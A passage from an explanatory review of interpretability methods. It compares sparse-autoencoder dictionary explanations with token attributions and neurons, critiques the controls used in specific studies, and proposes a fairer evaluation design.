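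Mamalakis and colleagues found the large gain when they added an optimiser, a second network that learns to combine the six explanations into one. For people with Alzheimer's disease, the optimiser's input-stability score was 5.05 without the dictionary and 1.62 with it, while sparseness fell from 0.42 to 0.27. But the optimiser is trained on the same stability and sparseness measures that are later used to evaluate it, so a good score is mainly evidence that the optimisation worked, as with a search for the ranking with the best comprehensiveness.

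Mamalakis and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to interpret the tokens that each version highlighted. Without the dictionary, the optimiser's highlights included instruction counts and patterns that resembled labels. With it, they included signs of cognitive decline and demographic risk factors. Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that the dictionary makes explanations more reliable, but ChatGPT's interpretations are evidence only that the explanations are plausible. If the classifier had learned to exploit the label-like patterns, the heat map that highlighted them would be more faithful, even though it looks less sensible.

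### Sharper heat maps for images

Sula reports the best-controlled gain of the three, although for images. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and treats them as tokens. TransMM, the method that Sula set out to improve, combines attention weights with gradients, much as GenAtt does for text. Sula's method, Feature-Gradient Attribution, adjusts its weights in three steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder encodes the activation at each patch as a list of feature strengths.
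2. The method multiplies each strength by the output's sensitivity to that feature and adds up the results to get a score for the patch.
3. Patches with scores above the median get more of TransMM's attention weight, and those below it get less. Depending on the settings, the adjustment can multiply or divide a weight by up to 50.

Both methods produce a heat map over the same patches, so the same removal test works for both. Faithfulness correlation, one such metric, replaces random sets of 20 patches with the image's average value and correlates the sum of each set's scores with the resulting change in the logit.

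| Images | TransMM | With the dictionary | With a shuffled dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.309 | 0.442 | 0.319 |
| Endoscopy | 0.479 | 0.525 | 0.480 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.314 | 0.358 | 0.250 |

Sula reports gains over TransMM of 9.7% to 43.0% on this metric. The gains were smaller, at 1.8% to 10.8%, when the test removed patches in order of their scores, and the smallest was not statistically significant. Sula chose the layers and settings for each dataset on validation images and measured the gains on separate test images, so tuning on the test data does not explain them.

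The shuffled dictionary assigns each feature's strength to the direction of another feature. The real dictionary beat it on every metric and dataset, and Sula takes this as strong evidence that the meaning of the features matters. But *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating*, a paper on the same method, includes a derivation that suggests another explanation. If $g$ is the gradient at a patch, the patch's score is

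$$s = \sum_k (g \cdot d_k)\,z_k = g \cdot \sum_k z_k d_k = g \cdot \hat x,$$

where $\hat x$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation $x$, apart from a constant. As *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating* points out, this differs from the direct score $g \cdot x$, which needs no dictionary, only by the gradient times the reconstruction error.

For example, suppose the gradient is (2, 1) and the activation is (3, 1). The direct score is 7. If two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have strengths of 2.9 and 0.9, the reconstruction is (2.9, 0.9) and the score is 6.7. Shuffling the directions changes the reconstruction to (0.9, 2.9) and the score to 4.7. The shuffled score is worse because the reconstruction no longer resembles the activation, whatever the two features mean.

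The shuffled control therefore can't show that the dictionary caused the gain. The right comparison is with the same method using the direct score. In the paper's experiments, the autoencoders captured more than 90% of the activation variance at every layer, so the two scores should usually be close. They could still differ if the output were unusually sensitive to the part the autoencoder missed.

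The dictionary does add a breakdown of each score by feature. One feature responded to watermarks and other text in photographs, and it often lowered the weight on those patches. The direct score could lower the weight too, but it would not show that text was the reason. The breakdown makes the explanation more informative, but the faithfulness metrics in these experiments do not measure that benefit.

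### Dictionaries with random parts

A dictionary can also score well without learning much about the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by fixing parts of an autoencoder at random values and training the rest. One version had random feature directions. Another had a random encoder, so chance largely determined which texts activated each feature. In a third, the feature directions could change during training but had to stay close to their random starting points.

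They compared these versions with fully trained autoencoders on several tests. Sparse probing measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept such as sentiment, where guessing scores 0.50. Causal editing replaces some feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A successful edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French. The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three training runs.

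| Test | Fully trained | Directions near random | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The versions were no easier to tell apart by their labels. When a language model used the labels to predict which texts would activate each feature, it was right 90% of the time for the fully trained autoencoder and 88% for the one with directions near random. Readable labels are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the concepts used by the model being explained.

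Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their random versions "match" fully trained autoencoders. Their headline figures use the best random version for each test, and no single version in the table comes close on all three. Across both models and all the layers tested, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better on variance explained in all 30 comparisons, on sparse probing in 21 of 30 and on causal editing in 20 of 30.

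The version that did best on causal editing is less random than its name suggests. Training could turn its directions by up to 37 degrees from their starting points (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). A direction at that limit can have a component of 0.6 along a learned direction. The version with completely random directions, which training could not turn, scored only 0.55 on causal editing.

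The more defensible conclusion is that a good score alone doesn't show that a dictionary has learned the right features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. None of the three explanation studies above included a partly random dictionary trained on the same data.

#### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations with known features. They created 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them. In the more realistic version, some directions appeared much more often than others.

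All four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the features they found were common. When every feature was equally likely, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, a close variant, recovered only 3 of the 3,200.

These results matter for explaining single predictions because a rare feature may cause an unusual output. An autoencoder can reconstruct most activations well and still have no direction for that feature. The explanation would then name more common features that overlap with the real cause. TopK's success did not extend to Gemma, where its partly random versions were again competitive with the fully trained version.

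### Neurons and other simple rivals

Sparse autoencoders are useful only if they improve on the units a model already has. The usual argument for them is that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. Marks and colleagues found support for this in Pythia-70M, where they needed far fewer dictionary nodes than neurons to explain subject-verb agreement.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* revisits that comparison on the larger Llama 3.1 8B. It uses the same grammatical task and scores both neurons and dictionary features with Integrated Gradients. It then selects circuits of increasing size and measures how well the model performs with only the circuit and with the circuit removed. This comparison is fairer than those with token methods because it uses the same scoring method and circuit sizes for both. The paper concludes that circuits of neurons are already sparse.

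Other recent work challenges the idea that neurons mix too many concepts to be interpretable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Anthropic researchers report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

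These findings weaken the main reason to expect dictionaries to do better than neurons. They do not show that neurons give more faithful explanations, because a unit with a clear meaning may have no effect on the output being explained. Neurons also have the practical advantage of no reconstruction error, because they are part of the model.

Mueller and colleagues (2025) found that dictionary features from sparse autoencoders did no better than neurons on one task in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that explain models' internal workings. The task is to find where a model represents a known variable, such as an intermediate step in a calculation. The best method learned its directions from labelled examples.

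In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that classifiers built on dictionary features were worse at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts than linear classifiers built on the same model's activations, particularly for unfamiliar kinds of prompts. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Detecting harmful prompts is a different task from explaining a prediction, so this is only indirect evidence about faithfulness, but it shows that a dictionary can lose information that the model's activations contain.

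Some gains may also come from using larger units than tokens. ConceptX, a 2025 method that scores concepts in a prompt without using a dictionary, did better on faithfulness than TokenSHAP, which scores individual tokens. If a dictionary explanation beats a token attribution, an evaluator should therefore try grouping the tokens into phrases before crediting the learned features.

### The case for dictionaries

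The strongest argument for dictionaries is that they can show why a token mattered, as the wound feature did for "and". Even if removing the word and removing the feature had the same effect on the output, the dictionary explanation would be more informative. But this depends on the feature's label being right, and a removal test doesn't check that.

Another defence is that features may be meaningful in groups even if single ones are not. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by letting a classifier use the five best features for each concept instead of one. The fully trained autoencoder in the table above scored 0.85 and the best random version scored 0.80, up from 0.72 and 0.69 with one feature. The lead grew from 0.03 to 0.05, which gives this defence some support, although Korznikov and colleagues consider the gaps too small to matter much.

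They also object that this defence would give up the main uses of dictionaries, because researchers label features, switch them off and strengthen them one at a time. If only groups of features had a meaning, the label on a single feature would be misleading. An explanation could still name groups, but researchers would have to show that they had not just picked convenient groups after seeing the result.

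Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, a language model that handles masked text, with a built-in layer of concepts instead of training a dictionary afterwards. The concepts are part of the calculation that users run, so removing one edits the model itself rather than a second network's approximation of it.

This removes one source of doubt, but a built-in concept can still have the wrong label, and the approach can't explain models trained in the ordinary way. Steerling also still relies on Integrated Gradients to score the words of the input, so its results do not show whether concepts explain a model more faithfully than token scores do.

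### Designing a fair test

A fair test would have every method explain the same output, such as the difference between two logits, using the same model and texts. The main difficulty is that token methods score words and dictionary methods score features. Deleting a word changes the activations in every later layer, while removing a feature changes one vector at one layer. Because deleting a word is the larger edit, it has an advantage on comprehensiveness if the evaluator compares only how far the output falls, but a disadvantage on any measure of side effects.

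One solution is to turn the dictionary explanation into token scores by tracing the features back to the words that activated them. The evaluator can then remove the same number of tokens for every method, using the same removal operator and random token sets. The comparison should also include a score that multiplies activations by gradients directly, because the algebra of Sula's method shows how easily a dictionary can get the credit for what that score does. This comparison tests whether a dictionary helps find important words, but it leaves out what the features mean.

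To compare the features themselves, the evaluator can run all the methods at the same layer. Integrated Gradients can score that layer's vectors instead of the input embeddings, SHAP can switch those vectors on and off, and rollout can start its multiplication there. The evaluator should then make the edits the same size, measured as the length of the change to the activations.

Suppose the vector at an important position has a length of 10, and a feature with a direction of length 1 has a strength of 3. These edits might have the following effects:

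| Edit | Length of the change | Fall in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the whole vector | 10 | 2.0 |
| Remove the feature | 3 | 1.5 |
| Shorten the whole vector | 3 | 0.6 |
| Move in a random direction | 3 | 0.2 |

In this invented example, removing the whole vector has the largest effect, but among edits of the same size, the feature edit lowers the logit by 0.9 more than the token method, which shortens the vector, and by 1.3 more than the random control. That would be good evidence that the dictionary had found something more specific than an important position. If shortening the vector had also lowered the logit by 1.5, the feature would have added nothing on this measure.

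Length measures an edit's size imperfectly, because a model may be very sensitive to short movements in some directions and unaffected by long ones in others. The evaluator should therefore test several sizes and report the whole curve. It would also help to report how much each edit changes unrelated outputs, as Wu and colleagues did.

The test needs other controls besides random directions. The evaluator should also remove randomly chosen features that are active on the same text, since these are more typical of what the model computes. The features should also be compared with neurons, using the same scoring method and edit sizes. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training their three partly random autoencoders alongside any new one, with identical data and settings. If a partly random dictionary explains predictions as well as the fully trained one, the gain doesn't come from the features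 that training found.

The evaluator must also keep reconstruction error out of the measured effect. One way is to subtract the feature from the original activation, as Wu and colleagues do. This preserves whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so the edited run can be compared with the original model. A study should still report how the model performs on the reconstruction alone, because a large drop would mean that the dictionary has no features for much of what the model uses. In the medical coding study, the model's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of correct codes found, fell only slightly with the standard autoencoder, from 0.262 to 0.258.

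None of these measures checks whether a feature's label is true. To test that, an evaluator could plant a shortcut based on a concept instead of a particular token. For example, they could train a classifier to assign one class to every review that mentions an animal, then explain its output for a review that mentions a horse. A perfect token attribution would highlight "horse", while a good dictionary explanation would name animals. Someone who read the dictionary explanation should be able to predict how the classifier would treat a review that mentions an otter, even if no otter appeared in the training data.
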